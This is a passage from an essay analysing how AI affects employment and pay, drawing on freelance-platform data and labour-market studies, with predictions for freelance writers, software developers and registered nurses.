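Because of this difference, microstock is a good guide to markets where AI sellers compete beside human ones, such as self-published novels, but it is too optimistic where customers can do the job themselves. Shutterstock's recent losses and the freelance platforms are better guides there. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance income, reports that Upwork's managers saw AI hit contracts of $500 or less. These are jobs like a poster or a few product descriptions, which a client can now finish without hiring anyone.

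Another objection is that most knowledge work is made to order and carries responsibility for errors. A company can't ignore a mistake in its tax return the way a café owner can ignore a slightly odd photograph. Working to order alone has not protected freelance writers and translators much, but responsibility is a stronger barrier. Richmond gives the example of court reporters. AI could do most of their work, but the law in most American jurisdictions requires a person to certify each transcript.

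Responsibility protects a role more reliably than it protects the number of people employed in it. If one court reporter could check and certify five times as many transcripts, courts would need fewer reporters unless they wanted many more transcripts. Richmond makes the same point about lawyers, and puts 24 per cent of American jobs in a group that may shrink even though people remain essential. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) names human resources specialists as an example. Another 18 per cent, including bookkeeping and data entry, face a higher risk of automation.

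These groups haven't predicted unemployment so far. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose 0.3 percentage points among people in the high-risk group and 0.6 points among those in jobs that Richmond expected to change least.

Stock income was also often a sideline. Amateurs could sell pictures for very little because they had other jobs, and no comparable group of hobbyists does payroll. But AI can push prices down in the same way, because it doesn't depend on the income either. The bigger difference is that a hobbyist whose royalties vanish still counts as a photographer in the statistics, while a salaried worker might lose a job, get a smaller pay rise or never get hired.

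Researchers disagree about whether AI is reducing employment or pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other work, while experienced workers' employment held steady and pay changed little. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment but a 6.7 per cent loss in real wage growth in exposed occupations. The loss was largest among low earners, with no measurable loss among top earners.

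Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, so they could have missed a fall in employment among young workers. That wouldn't explain their result for pay, because losing low-paid beginners should raise an occupation's average wage. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The effect on beginners has the most detailed data and matches what freelancers and young photographers describe, but it isn't settled.

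### Predictions for three occupations

Freelance writers who take routine commercial jobs are exposed to replacement by AI. Clients can generate a product description themselves and judge whether it is good enough, and a mistake does little harm. Huxiu cites the data firm Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 and found 32 per cent fewer for writing and 20 per cent fewer for translation.

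The number of freelance writing and translation jobs should keep falling, even if the world uses more text. Average pay per job might hold steady or rise because the lowest-paid jobs will disappear first, so a rising average wouldn't mean that writers were recovering. The writers who remain will mostly be those whose clients need someone to take responsibility for the words, as in medical or legal translation. The prediction would be wrong if writing and translation jobs grew as fast as other freelance work for two years in a row and writers' total earnings kept up with inflation.

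The number of jobs for software developers could rise or fall. Demand for software is probably elastic, and developers still have to check code and decide when to release it. AI agents raised finished releases by about 30 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, that would mean 14 per cent more jobs if people kept all the work, but they won't keep all of it.

Freelance data show the same split. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related projects on Upwork had larger budgets than others and used many more hours of labour, at almost the same hourly rate. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90 per cent higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, while their average value was 13 per cent lower. Total spending on them therefore rose by about 65 per cent. But Vollna counted 27 per cent fewer IT and networking projects in 2025, and clients asked for expert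 experience in nearly half of the AI-related ones.

Experienced developers will most likely keep their jobs and work on larger projects, while beginners struggle to get hired. If the number of experienced developers fell by more than a tenth by 2030 while companies spent more on software, AI would have taken over the checking as well, and developers would be in the same position as the exposed writers. If companies returned to hiring beginners at the 2022 rate while using more AI, the prediction about beginners would be wrong.

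Registered nurses are protected because they have to be at the bedside, they answer for their decisions, and one nurse can't look after a million patients, so no nurse could earn anything like Röhr's income. AI can take over some of the paperwork. Suppose notes fill a quarter of a shift and AI halves the time they take. Each nurse could then care for about 14 per cent more patients. If the price elasticity of demand for care is 0.5 and hospitals pass on the whole saving, they would need about 6 per cent fewer nurses. Many hospitals would probably use some of the time for better care instead, and an ageing population could easily outweigh the remaining fall in demand for nurses.

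Nurse numbers should therefore follow patient numbers and health budgets much more closely than the spread of AI. This prediction would be wrong if hospitals that adopted AI cut nurses per patient by well over 6 per cent relative to similar hospitals that did not, and their patients did no worse. Robots that could lift, wash and treat patients would remove the physical barrier to replacing nurses, and regulators could weaken the legal one by letting one nurse supervise many AI-monitored wards.
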